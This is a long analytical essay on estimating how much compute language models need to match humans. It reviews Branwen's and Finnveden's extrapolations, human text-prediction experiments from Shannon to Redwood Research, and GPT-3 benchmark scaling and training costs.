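Finnveden restated the estimate as two figures. If progress continued at its past rate, models might need only about 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 3,000 times GPT-3's compute, to make as few errors as paid crowd workers on the benchmarks closest to next-word prediction. If progress on LAMBADA slowed to the general rate, they would need about 10³⁰ FLOP. The figures differ only because of the assumed slope. The higher one is close to Branwen's own, so Finnveden in effect treats Branwen's result as the pessimistic case.

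Branwen returned to the subject in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), where he wrote of two years of progress across deep learning that "the curves have not bent". This judgement makes a modest extension of the compute curve more credible, but his estimate needed the curve to hold for more than six orders of magnitude. The judgement also provides no evidence about the human score.

### Accuracy on LAMBADA

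Accuracy is better than perplexity for comparing models with people on LAMBADA, because at least one estimate of human accuracy has a source. The next table gives the results Brown and colleagues published for GPT-3 and four smaller models of the same design. Training compute is calculated with the 6ND rule, using 300 billion tokens for each model.

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Zero-shot accuracy | Few-shot accuracy |
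|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2×10²⁰ | 42.7% | 22.0% |
| 2.7 billion | 5×10²¹ | 67.1% | 78.1% |
| 6.7 billion | 1×10²² | 70.3% | 79.1% |
| 13 billion | 2×10²² | 72.5% | 81.3% |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 3×10²³ | 76.2% | 86.4% |

GPT-2 scored 63.2% on LAMBADA, and the best published result before GPT-3 was 68.0%, from Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG. Some researchers had taken the small gains up to Turing-NLG as a sign that scaling was reaching diminishing returns on this benchmark. With examples in the prompt, the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 beat Turing-NLG by ten points.

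These results allow a rough check of Finnveden's lower figure. The few-shot error rate fell from 21.9% at 2.7 billion parameters to 13.6% at 175 billion. A straight line through those two points on log-log axes reaches 5%, OpenAI's figure for people, at about 2×10²⁷ FLOP. The zero-shot error rate of the same two models fell more slowly, and a line through those points reaches 5% at about 2×10³² FLOP. Changing the prompt format therefore moves the estimate by five orders of magnitude, more than the difference between Finnveden's two figures.

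Factors other than scale also affect the score. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) introduced T0, a model trained on prompts for many tasks and comparable in size to the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. T0 scored only 40.5% on LAMBADA, and a related model without that training scored 10.7%. Both scores are from the variant of the dataset used for GPT-3, on which T0 did better than on the official one.

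The T0 paper suggests that GPT-3's lead may have come partly from having trained on test passages. LAMBADA's passages come from the Book Corpus, a collection of novels that the paper says was in GPT-3's training data, and the paper cites an estimate that 57% of the test passages were in that data. Brown and colleagues had tried to remove such overlaps before training, but a bug left some in, and they could not afford to retrain the model. When they then removed every test passage that might overlap with the training data, GPT-3's accuracy on the rest was within 0.5% of its accuracy on the full test.

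That is fairly good evidence against a large effect from memorisation. Brown and colleagues conceded that the remaining passages might be easier, which would hide an effect. But they saw no clear difference in the pattern for small models, which are unlikely to memorise much.

Human accuracy on LAMBADA is less certain. Chu and colleagues estimate it at 86%, well below the "95%+" in OpenAI's table. GPT-3's few-shot score of 86.4% in 2020 matched human performance by the lower estimate, but by the higher one GPT-3 made nearly three times as many errors as people.

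The two accuracies also suggest different perplexities. Imagine a reader whose best guess always gets a probability of 86% and is right that often, with the remaining 14% spread evenly over ten other words that include the answer whenever the guess is wrong. That reader would have a perplexity of about 2.1, slightly worse than GPT-3's few-shot score. At 95% instead of 86%, the perplexity would be about 1.4.

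Mistakes in the text of the novels would limit both scores. In one passage that Paperno and colleagues print as an example, a man "through his cigarette away". That misspelling leaves the answer easy to guess, but other mistakes might not, and even a few of those would raise perplexity considerably. If a careful reader gave the final word one chance in 10,000 in 2% of passages and was certain of it in all the others, the reader's perplexity would be 1.2. By Branwen's method, moving the human perplexity from 1.2 to 1.5 changes the compute needed by a factor of more than ten million.

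## Experiments on how well people predict text

Branwen took his human score from LAMBADA because he had no good measurement of how well people predict ordinary text. Researchers have tried to measure this since 1951, first character by character in a printed book and later token by token on web pages. Their results suggest that human loss is well above GPT-3's, whereas Branwen assumed it was half of GPT-3's.

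### Shannon's guessing game

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, set out to estimate the entropy of English in bits per letter. Frequency tables for letters and words gave him about 2.3 bits when he counted patterns up to eight letters long, but they could not capture longer patterns such as grammar and meaning. English speakers already know a great deal about these patterns, so he had people predict the text.

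The subject sees a text up to some point and guesses the next character, which is one of 26 letters or a space. The subject keeps guessing until correct, and the experimenter records the number of guesses. In one passage of 102 characters, the subject guessed 79 characters on the first try and 8 on the second. Only 8 characters took more than five guesses.

To see why these counts measure information, imagine that the subject has an identical twin who would make the same guesses in the same order. Given only the list of counts, the twin could reconstruct the whole text, so the list contains as much information as the text does. Most of the counts are 1, which means that the list, and therefore the text, contains fairly little. If qᵢ is the share of characters that took i guesses, the entropy lies between two bounds:

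Σ i × (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) × log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ qᵢ × log₂ qᵢ

The upper bound is the loss of a predictor that always gives its first guess the probability q₁, its second q₂, and so on. A reader who could also tell how likely each guess was to be right would have a lower loss. The lower bound is the entropy of the most predictable text that could produce the same counts. It strictly applies only to a perfect predictor, though Shannon's rough calculations suggested that it also held for his results.

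For his main experiment, Shannon took samples from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. The subject could use a dictionary and tables of letter and word frequencies. Given the 100 preceding characters, the subject guessed the next character correctly on the first try 80 times out of 100 and on the second try 7 times. If the other 13 are spread evenly over the third to twelfth guesses, the formulas give bounds of 0.67 and 1.34 bits per character. Shannon calculated bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 from the actual counts. With only 14 preceding characters, the bounds were 1.2 and 2.1.

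Only the upper figure resembles a human score. The lower figure, 0.6, is a limit on how predictable the text could be, and no subject demonstrated a loss that low. Branwen's essay gives the human loss as about 0.7 bits per character, close to this limit. Mahoney, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, compared the two bounds with the known entropies of computer models and concluded that the true entropy of English was probably 1.1 bits per character or less.

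### Cover and King's gamblers

A guess shows which character a person thinks is most likely, but not how confident the person is. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, solved this by having people bet. At each step the subject divides all of his or her capital among the 27 characters, and the stake on the correct one pays 27 for 1. The capital grows fastest in the long run if the stakes match the probabilities, so the bets reveal a full set of probabilities. If the subject starts with a capital of 1 and has S after n characters, the loss in bits per character is:

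loss = log₂ 27 − (1/n) × log₂ S

A subject who knows nothing spreads the money evenly, ends with the starting capital and has a loss of 4.75 bits per character. According to the textbook *Elements of Information Theory* (2006), 12 subjects bet on 75 characters from the biography Shannon had used, and the result was 1.34 bits per character. At that rate, $1 would have grown to about $10⁷⁷.

The subjects were students and professors at Stanford. They could read the book up to the start of the test passage and had help from statistical models, and they spent an average of five hours each, or about four minutes per character. Even so, their scores varied widely, and *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) reports a range from 1.29 to 1.90 bits. When Cover and King combined everyone's bets, the result was 1.25. The estimate of 1.34 comes from the subjects' average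 winnings, which depend almost entirely on the best gambler. The average of their individual scores was 1.59.

A recurrent neural network, an older design than the transformer, later scored 1.31 bits on the same 75 characters. That is about as good as the best of the 12 people, but 75 characters are too few to show which did better.

### From bits per character to loss per token

These figures cannot be used directly in a scaling law, because they describe a different task. Both experiments used text without punctuation or capitals, and Teahan and Cleary found that this simplification alone improved their compression program's performance by about 10%. Both also used a single well-edited book. The same program needed 2.01 bits per character for Malone's biography but 2.24 for a novel by Thomas Hardy, and Shannon noted that newspapers, scientific writing and poetry were generally harder for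 people to predict.

We can still make a rough conversion if we assume that web text is as predictable per character as Malone's simplified prose and that a token averages 4.5 characters. That is the average for OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, according to *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, a 2022 post by researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Shannon's upper bound then becomes 1.3 × 4.5 = 5.85 bits per token, or 4.05 nats. The table converts the other figures in the same way and adds the model losses from the previous section.

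| Predictor or limit | Bits per character | Nats per token | Perplexity per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branwen's assumed human loss | 0.28 | 0.86 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 0.55 | 1.73 | 5.6 |
| Shannon's lower bound | 0.6 | 1.87 | 6.5 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74 | 2.30 | 10 |
| Cover and King's best subject | 1.29 | 4.02 | 56 |
| Shannon's upper bound | 1.3 | 4.05 | 58 |
| Cover and King's average subject | 1.59 | 4.96 | 143 |

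Every measured human score is far above GPT-3's loss, and Branwen's threshold is less than half of Shannon's lower bound. Most of the differences between the tasks favour the people, who had simpler text, reference tables and plenty of time. The main exception is context, since Shannon's subject saw only 100 characters, while GPT-3 can use about 2,000 tokens. But Cover and King's subjects could read the book up to the test passage, and the best of them did no better than Shannon's upper bound.

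Recent work suggests that the entropy itself depends a good deal on context. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) used language models to look for structure over long stretches of text, and found that a larger share of characters becomes almost certain as context grows. This may help explain why Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' 2026 estimate of the irreducible loss, 0.38 to 0.48 bits per byte, is below Shannon's lower bound.

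The source of the text may matter too. Scharringhausen (2026) found in *Entropy in Large Language Models* that model output has lower entropy per word than natural English, so web pages that contain a lot of it should be easier to predict. If the irreducible loss is below half a bit per character, the human loss of 1.3 bits is more than twice as high.

### People against small language models

The human perplexity of 12 that Branwen found for the One Billion Word benchmark was extrapolated from ratings of sentences, not measured by asking people to predict text. In 2017, Shen and colleagues asked people to rate how human various sentences looked, fitted a curve to the ratings given to weak language models, and extended it to the rating given to real sentences. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), by Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and colleagues, rejects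 the figure because the curve extends so far beyond the data. Their own study, which grew out of the Redwood post, tested people and models on the same task, using passages from OpenWebText.

The first experiment measured accuracy. Sixty people took part for $30 an hour. They were Redwood staff and advisers or members of the Facebook group Bountied Rationality. A website showed each player a random passage one token at a time, and the player guessed each token before seeing the right answer. The players made 18,530 guesses in total. The researchers excluded the 6.3% of cases in which the right answer was a line break or another token that players could not enter.

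The players guessed the right token 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text, and GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with 125 million parameters, beat every player. Practice made little difference. Seven players guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, and their accuracy was between 26% and 32%.

The models might have had an unfair advantage if they had trained on the test passages, so Shlegeris and colleagues checked for this using the Pile, GPT-Neo's training collection. GPT-Neo-125M was right 48.1% of the time on text from its training set and 48.3% of the time on text held back from training, so memorisation probably explains very little. They also cite an earlier experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, in which the combined guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time on a podcast transcript and GPT-2 was right 36% of the time.

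Accuracy ignores how much probability a predictor gives to its other guesses, so the second experiment estimated perplexity. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, but people can compare two. If h(x) is the probability a reader gives to token x, and y is the token that actually came next, then

h(y) = 1 ÷ Σ (h(x) ÷ h(y))

where the sum runs over every token, including y itself. For example, if a reader thinks one alternative is twice as likely as the right token, another is equally likely and all others are impossible, the ratios are 1, 2 and 1. They add up to 4, so the reader gives the right token a probability of 1/4.

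Covering the whole vocabulary would still take about 50,000 comparisons for each position in the text. The researchers therefore sampled a few alternatives from GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model that mostly picks plausible tokens. They divided each ratio by g(x), the probability that GPT-2 picked that alternative, and averaged the results to estimate the full sum. The estimates of h(y) at 120 positions then give the human loss. The method pools everyone's answers, as if all readers assigned the same probabilities.

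Fifty-four participants saw up to 120 tokens of a passage and two candidates for the next token, one real and one generated by GPT-2. They chose one of 11 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that the first candidate was the real one. A participant who thought that GPT-2 imitated real text perfectly would have no way to tell the candidates apart and should always answer 50%, however likely each token seemed. To prevent this, the scoring rule multiplied the score for each answer by the probability that GPT-2 gave to the correct token. This weighting cancels out the advantage of knowing that a token GPT-2 rarely picks is more likely to be the real one. Under this rule, the best strategy was to answer h(x) ÷ (h(x) + h(y)), where h(x) and h(y) are the participant's own probabilities that the first and second candidates would come next in the passage.

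The researchers used the same method to estimate the perplexity of GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million parameters, and of a two-layer model with 14 million. They calculated GPT-2 small's perplexity directly. According to the Redwood post, people did worse than all three models. The post also calls the result inconsistent with Shannon's range, which it converts to a perplexity of 7 to 60 per token, so the post's estimate for people was presumably above 60. For comparison, GPT-Neo-125M had a perplexity of about 29 on held-out text from the Pile.

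### How far the tests understate people

The accuracy result is the stronger of the two, but one weakness is that players didn't know GPT-2's vocabulary. For example, a space usually belongs to the token after it. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words (62% of the total), the gap between people and models shrank considerably. It's unclear how much of this came from removing the tokenisation problem, because the filter also removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do.

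Another limitation is that five hours of practice is very little compared with the years a chess or Go player trains before being treated as a standard for human ability. The flat payment in the perplexity experiment may also have encouraged participants to rush. They received $15 for 120 comparisons, which took about 30 minutes, or 15 seconds each, compared with four minutes per character in Cover and King's experiment. Shlegeris and colleagues accept that with enough practice some people might beat GPT-2 small or even the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, but they think it very unlikely that anyone could beat much larger models.

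The estimate of human perplexity is much less certain than the estimate of accuracy. Some participants found the scoring hard to understand, and misjudged probabilities raise the perplexity estimate sharply. Someone who answers 99% when 80% was justified changes the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities from 4 to 99. Part of the high perplexity therefore reflects people's difficulty in stating probabilities rather than a poor grasp of the text.

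The estimated loss can also be too low, because a small sample of alternatives tends to miss the rare ones that add most to the sum. In a test on models very different from GPT-2 small, the method underestimated the loss by up to 0.5 bits with about 40 alternatives per position, and the human data had only about 10. Shlegeris and colleagues conclude that they cannot measure human perplexity precisely but have reasonable evidence that it is high.

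*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) raises a different objection, that models may predict text better than people because they store more general knowledge. This is very plausible, since Teahan and Cleary estimate that a 30-year-old has heard between 35 and 550 million words, while GPT-3 processed 300 billion tokens. But extrapolating loss to human level requires only a measure of how well people predict the text, so the reason models do better doesn't affect it.

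### What this does to the human threshold

The LessWrong discussion that prompted Branwen's estimate was about whether predicting internet text as well as a person would require general intelligence. On this evidence it doesn't, because models with about a hundred million parameters predicted web text better than the people in these experiments but could not reliably write a coherent page.

Predicting text differs from writing it because a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to give suitable probabilities to all the continuations that other writers might have chosen. Much of the loss depends on choices of wording and sentence structure that don't affect whether a text makes sense. A small model can learn writers' habits in these choices from billions of examples even if it can't follow an argument.

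Branwen's threshold was therefore too high. Training a model with 125 million parameters on as many tokens as GPT-3 takes about 1/1,400 of GPT-3's compute. If people predict web text no better than such a model, Branwen's estimate of 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute is about three billion times too high. Even if practised people could match a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the threshold would be about 1/130 of GPT-3's compute.

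This leaves a version of Branwen's argument that does not depend on average human loss. Branwen argues that a model learns spelling, grammar and common phrases first, because they affect almost every token, and that understanding matters most for the last fractions of a bit. Most tokens are easy or arbitrary, and only a few depend on remembering who is dead in a story or working out what follows from a premise, so an average over all tokens hides performance on these few.

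Suppose that one token in 100 depends on following an argument. A careful reader gives the right token a probability of 1/2, and a model gives it 1/50. The model's loss on that token is 3.2 nats higher than the reader's, but this adds only 0.03 nats to its average loss. If the model's loss is 0.05 nats lower than the reader's on each of the other 99 tokens, its average loss is lower too. The scaling law also doesn't show when the model will catch up on the tokens that depend on following an argument. At a loss of 2.0 nats, lowering the average by another 0.03 nats takes only about 40% more compute, but the improvement may come entirely from the other tokens.

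The ranking of people and small models can reverse when a test keeps only words that depend on the wider context, as LAMBADA does. The 125-million-parameter GPT-3 model scored 42.7% zero-shot on LAMBADA, about half of Chu and colleagues' estimate for people. On ordinary web text, GPT-Neo-125M, a model of the same size, beat all 60 players. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* makes the compatible point that a model can be better than people at predicting the next token and still be poor at planning.

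The argument is a good reason to think that small reductions in loss can matter long after a model has passed the human average, but it doesn't support any particular compute threshold. To support one, a forecaster would need to measure human loss on the difficult tokens and fit a separate scaling law to the same tokens.

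## Lukas Finnveden's extrapolation of GPT-3's benchmark scores

Benchmarks avoid the problem of measuring human loss, because researchers have often tested people on the same questions as models. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden (2020) estimated that a larger version of GPT-3 would need at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute to get near-perfect scores on the benchmarks in the GPT-3 paper, and more likely than not would need no more than 100,000 to a million times as much.

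Finnveden used the few-shot scores of eight models, from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. He fitted a curve of score against loss for each kind of task, extended the curves to lower losses, and used a formula from Kaplan and colleagues to work out the compute needed for each loss.

### Why he plotted scores against loss

Brown and colleagues had plotted scores against model size, but they trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens. Under the 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and data, the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, needed only about 8 billion tokens, so it was trained on about 36 times the efficient number. For GPT-3, the ratio was only about two. The small models therefore scored unusually well for their size, and a trend line through all eight starts too high and rises too slowly.

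An earlier post, *Predictions for GPT-N*, extrapolated from model size. It examined 63 benchmarks, mostly by eye, and estimated that about half the skills would improve little with larger models. Scores seemed to be levelling off on LAMBADA and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a story or a set of instructions. Some of that flattening probably came from the small models' extra training, and some was unavoidable because accuracy has to level off as it approaches 100%.

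Finnveden instead used each model's loss on text held back from training, which he read off the published training curves. He put the loss on a logarithmic axis. If loss follows a power law in compute, model size or data, the axis can be relabelled to show that quantity instead.

This step depends on what Finnveden called his crucial assumption, that models with the same loss do equally well on benchmarks. The method would fail if small models trained on a lot of text were systematically better or worse at the tasks than large models with the same loss trained on less text. He was happy to assume that this was not the case, and hoped that small deviations on single benchmarks would average out.

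GPT-3's results cannot test the assumption, because all eight models were trained on the same amount of text, so no two model sizes reached the same loss. Kaplan and colleagues provide some support for it. They found that a model's loss on other kinds of text depended almost entirely on its loss on the training distribution and not on how long it had trained. But they measured loss on books and encyclopedia articles, not the ability to answer questions.

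The irreducible loss is another difficulty, but Finnveden suspected that benchmark scores would keep improving with compute at roughly the same rate even if the loss flattened. His forecast is therefore about how scores change with compute, and loss is a convenient way to connect the two.

### Eleven kinds of task on one scale

The benchmarks fall into 11 categories. Some test knowledge, such as naming the war film inspired by a campaign in the Aegean. Others test reading comprehension, common sense, translation or choosing a sensible ending. Winograd tasks involve identifying which person or thing a pronoun refers to. SuperGLUE is a standard suite of eight language tests, and another category is analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The remaining categories are arithmetic, unscrambling words, and ANLI (Adversarial Natural Language Inference), which tests the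 ability to judge whether a statement follows from a passage.

Raw scores on these tests are not comparable. Guessing gets 25% on a test with four options and almost nothing on a test that requires a written answer. Finnveden therefore rescaled each score:

normalised score = (score − score from guessing) ÷ (maximum score − score from guessing)

For some tests, the baseline was the score from always giving the most common answer. Finnveden guessed the maximum scores. Where researchers had reported a human score, he assumed that the maximum was about 5 points higher. For translation, he found no good data and chose a maximum of 55 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference version.

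People score 95.6% on HellaSwag, so the maximum is effectively 100%. When scores are rescaled so that random guessing (25%) counts as 0% and the maximum as 100%, GPT-3's few-shot score of 79.3% becomes (79.3 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25), or 72%, and the human score becomes 94%.

Other benchmarks are more sensitive to the guessed maximum. GPT-3 scored 39.5 BLEU when translating Romanian into English, which is 72% of a maximum of 55 but 88% of a maximum of 45. LAMBADA has two competing human scores. GPT-3 has reached 95% of the maximum if people get 86%, which makes the maximum 91%, but only 86% of the maximum if people get 95%. The rule, applied literally to the SAT analogies, would put the maximum below GPT-3's score of 65.2%, since college applicants averaged 57%.

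Finnveden then averaged the categories, weighting them equally. Brown and colleagues had instead averaged 42 individual benchmarks, and their few-shot curve rises sharply between the two largest models. Much of that rise comes from arithmetic, which has ten benchmarks, compared with about 4.5 in the average category. GPT-3 averaged about 49% on those ten, and the 13-billion-parameter model averaged below 18%. That difference adds at least 7 points to an average of 42 benchmarks but only about 3 to an average of 11 categories.

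With equal weights, most of the acceleration disappears. Finnveden considered this weighting better but "hardly ideal", because one unusual set of analogy questions counts as much as all of SuperGLUE. No weighting is clearly right, so the average measures performance on this collection of tests, not language ability in general.

Most of the categories improved at similar rates and in fairly straight lines. Finnveden found this surprising because the tasks are so different. But he noted that researchers choose benchmarks that are neither too easy nor too hard for current models, which would make the curves look alike even if the underlying skills developed differently.

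### Straight lines and S-curves

Finnveden fitted the scores in two ways. One was a straight line against the logarithm of the loss. The other was a sigmoid, or logistic curve, from 0 to 100% with its steepest point at 50%. With compute C on the horizontal axis, the sigmoid is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + (C₀ ÷ C)^k)

where C₀ is the compute at which the score reaches 50% and k sets how steep the curve is. Far below C₀ the score grows approximately as (C ÷ C₀)^k. Far above it, the remaining error shrinks as (C₀ ÷ C)^k, which is a power law like those for loss.

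Finnveden expected the straight lines to be too optimistic above about 90%, because progress would probably slow before then, but he would not have been shocked if they predicted scores decently up to that point. He thought the sigmoids were a more sensible middle estimate and were more likely to predict too little progress than too much. A sigmoid starts to bend at 50%, while the measured scores still looked straight and might stay straight until 80% or 90%. He called this speculation that "could go either way".

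The choice between the two fits matters most for scores near the maximum. The next table shows both fits applied to HellaSwag using only two models, so it's a rough illustration and not Finnveden's own result. The normalised scores are 40% for the model with 1.3 billion parameters, at a loss of 2.2 nats, and 72% for GPT-3, at about 1.8 nats. The conversion from loss to compute uses his formula, given below.

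| Normalised HellaSwag score | Multiple of GPT-3's compute, straight line | Multiple of GPT-3's compute, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 10 |
| 94% (people) | 3 | 70 |
| 99% | 7 | 30,000 |

The two fits agree at both data points, but at 99% their compute estimates differ by a factor of more than 4,000. A forecast of "near-optimal" performance therefore depends heavily on how close to optimal counts as "near". On the sigmoid fit, matching human performance takes 70 times GPT-3's compute, and removing most of the remaining errors takes a further increase of several hundred times.

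The upper half of an S-curve is also hard to predict from points on its lower half. A curve that levels off at 100% and one that levels off at 50% can be close together at first. With suitable midpoints, the second is at 4.5% when the first is at 4.7%, and at 10.7% when the first is at 11.9%. Random variation in test scores can easily hide such small differences. On the hardest part of ANLI, for example, Brown and colleagues put the standard deviation of a model's score at 1.2 points. But when the first curve reaches 50%, the second is at 33% and can rise only about 17 points more.

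Finnveden's fits avoid this ambiguity only because he fixed the top of every curve in advance at his guessed maximum. He also assumed that each curve is symmetrical, so a category that rises quickly from chance level must approach its maximum quickly too. The GPT-3 scores don't establish this symmetry, and later formulas, such as power laws with breaks, let the slopes differ. Finnveden later checked his forecast against PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), he reported that the average was on trend but conceded that using sigmoids "was never that well-motivated".

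### The tasks that left the common trend

Arithmetic, word scrambling and ANLI did not improve steadily like the other benchmarks. Finnveden did not fit straight lines to these three, and he did not fit a sigmoid to ANLI either, but he still included all three in the average.

The arithmetic tests required the exact answer to problems such as 48 plus 76. The 13-billion-parameter model got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time and scored less than 10% on everything else. GPT-3 scored 100% on two-digit addition, 80% on three-digit addition and about 25% on four-digit addition. Memorisation probably explains little of this, because Brown and colleagues found only 17 of the test's 2,000 three-digit additions in the training data, and GPT-3's mistakes included failing to carry a 1.

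In the scrambling tests, models had to recover a word after its letters had been rearranged or symbols had been inserted between them, for example by turning "criroptuon" back into "corruption". GPT-3 removed inserted symbols correctly 67% of the time but solved only 15% of the hardest anagrams, and no model could reliably recover a word spelled backwards.

ANLI is designed to be difficult. Paid workers wrote its questions in three rounds, each time trying to fool a model that had trained on the questions from earlier rounds. In one question, a passage describes melee weapons as being for hand-to-hand combat rather than fighting at a distance, and the model must recognise that this contradicts the claim that they are good for both. Each question has three possible answers, so guessing gets 33%, and every model smaller than GPT-3 scored almost exactly that. On the third-round questions, GPT-3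 closed nearly half the gap between guessing and the best published result.

Finnveden thought arithmetic and scrambling improved suddenly because they are narrow tasks, which become easy once a model has learned the trick. He took the jumps as some evidence that particular abilities can appear abruptly, but because average performance improved steadily, he was less worried that scaling alone would suddenly improve models across a wide range of tasks.

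Tokenisation may also explain part of the jumps. A model that receives "corruption" as one or two tokens is not given its letters, and Brown and colleagues noted that the scrambling tasks require it to work out what a token contains. If that was the main obstacle, scores jumped when a model had learned enough spelling, and a model that read single characters might have improved much earlier and more smoothly.

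A curve fitted to the arithmetic scores of the seven smaller models would have failed to predict most of GPT-3's arithmetic ability. Smooth improvement in the average score across known tasks is weak evidence about when performance on a new task will start to improve.

### From loss to compute beyond the crossover

To turn a loss into an amount of compute, Finnveden had to deal with the contradiction between OpenAI's compute law and its data law. He placed the crossover at about 10¹² parameters. Beyond that point, he assumed that a model would learn everything useful from its text in a single pass, as Henighan and colleagues had suggested, and he used the formula that combines model size with data. Kaplan and colleagues had fitted that formula with slightly different constants from those in their separate laws, and Finnveden used these:

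L(N, D) = ((6.4×10¹³ ÷ N)^0.74 + 1.8×10¹³ ÷ D)^0.103

With a single pass over the data, which costs 6ND, the cheapest way to reach a given loss is to use

D = 2.4×10¹³ × (N ÷ 6.4×10¹³)^0.74

Data therefore grows as N^0.74, and compute, which is proportional to N × D, grows as N^1.74. A model ten times as large needs 5.5 times the data and 55 times the compute. Along this path the loss falls roughly as C^−0.044, more slowly than the C^−0.050 of the compute law. At 10¹² parameters the formula gives 1.1 trillion tokens and about 7×10²⁴ FLOP.

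For models below the crossover, a single pass is not enough to learn everything useful, so the formula gives too little compute. GPT-3 used about six times as much compute as the formula gives for its loss. Finnveden thought his method would probably underestimate the compute of future models by at most this factor. The factor corresponds to a loss for GPT-3 of about 1.8 nats, which, according to the formula, a model with 59 billion parameters could reach on 140 billion tokens. Using the 1.73 nats from Brown and colleagues' fitted curve instead would have given a factor of only about 2.5.

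He also tried the constants from the separate laws, which raised his compute estimates by a factor of two to five. He regarded that range as the minimum uncertainty. It does not cover errors in the benchmark fits or in the scaling law's form, and he acknowledged that something unpredictable might happen where the two laws begin to conflict.

### How much compute, and at what price

Finnveden concluded that near-optimal scores would require at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute. He would have been somewhat surprised if 100 times had been enough, but thought 10,000 times might be. He considered it more likely than not that models would reach those scores with 100,000 to 1 million times GPT-3's compute, which would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion in 2020 prices.

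The table shows what such runs would involve according to his formula. Costs use his price of one dollar for 2.4×10¹⁷ FLOP.

| Multiple of GPT-3's compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss (nats per token) | Cost in 2020 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 trillion | 6 trillion | 1.23 | $1.3 billion |
| 100,000 | 130 trillion | 41 trillion | 1.00 | $130 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 480 trillion | 110 trillion | 0.91 | $1.3 trillion |

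At the same price, training GPT-3 would have cost $1.3 million, about a quarter of the $5 million that Branwen assumed. Using Branwen's figure would multiply every cost in the table by nearly four.

Finnveden expected the actual cost to be lower. He cut the estimate by perhaps a factor of ten, to $10–100 billion, to account for better methods and possible data shortages. Cheaper hardware over the following five to ten years would reduce it to about $1–10 billion. The hardware forecast was uncertain because past rates of improvement varied. The price of computing had fallen tenfold every three to four years over the previous four or five decades, but had fallen tenfold only once in the previous 12 years. He also thought that new designs or training methods might make models one or two orders of magnitude more efficient within five years.

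The amount of text was a more serious obstacle. Finnveden estimated that Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web pages, contained slightly more than a trillion tokens. Adding other languages might double that, and Google's 40 million scanned books might contain about 4 trillion words. He also considered private email and video, though he expected video to carry less information per byte. He concluded that developers could probably get at least ten times as much text as Common Crawl contained, but that using poorer sources might make training up to ten times more expensive. Ten times Common Crawl would be enough for the first row of the table, but the other two rows need roughly 40 and 100 times.

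The losses in the lower rows are also doubtful, because a real model probably could not reach them. By the same rough conversion as for Branwen's threshold, 1.00 nats per token is 0.23 nats per character, which is below Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' range for the irreducible loss of web text. The forecast could still hold, because Finnveden expected scores to keep rising with compute after the loss flattened, but it relies on that expectation for most of its range.

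Running the models would be expensive too. In 2020, one cent bought about 250 tokens (180 words) of GPT-3 input or output. If the price rose in proportion to size, a model with about 30 trillion parameters would cost one cent per word, about as much as paying someone $10 an hour to write 15 words a minute. The models in the last two rows would cost about 4 and 15 cents per word. Finnveden thought such prices would limit a model's use for small, routine tasks as long as it was worse than people at all of them.

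Cheaper computing helps less with running a model than with training it if developers spend the savings on larger models. If computing becomes ten times cheaper and a developer uses ten times as much of it for training, the model can be 3.8 times as large, because training compute grows as model size to the power 1.74. The cost per word then falls by a factor of only 2.7.

Finnveden's upper figure is close to Branwen's estimate of 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, but this agreement does not strongly confirm either figure. Both relied on OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, and Branwen calculated the compute needed to match an estimate of human loss that was probably far too low.

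### What near-optimal scores would show

Finnveden doubted that a model with near-optimal scores would be generally as intelligent as a person. None of the benchmarks tests the limits of human ability, so even a perfect score would not be direct evidence of superhuman performance. It would also show little about whether a model could make long-term plans, understand a particular person deeply or come up with new scientific ideas. His best guess was that a scaled-up language model that beat these benchmarks would still be much worse than people at many important tasks.

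He also pointed out that it is hard to judge how impressive a benchmark is. People can describe the reasoning they would use to answer a question, but a model may find statistical patterns that give the right answer without that reasoning. For example, one common-sense question is whether to find something lost on a carpet by putting a hair net or a solid seal over the end of a vacuum cleaner. A person imagines the air flowing through the net, while a model might use some regularity in how people write correct and incorrect answers.

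Test designers often try to prevent such shortcuts by removing questions that an existing model can answer. This keeps a benchmark difficult but makes the remaining questions less representative of ordinary language use. A low score may then reflect how the designers chose the questions, and a model could be very useful long before it passed the test.

For these reasons, Finnveden would not have been very impressed by a model that reached human level on one benchmark after thousands of training examples. He thought it would mean much more if a single model reached human level on almost all the benchmarks with at most 100 examples of each. A model that sees only a few examples has less opportunity to learn a test's quirks, and success on so many tasks would suggest that it could learn many others the same way, including some that people are paid to do. He also found GPT-3 more impressive in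 use than its scores implied, which suggested that it was not solving the benchmarks in an especially narrow way.

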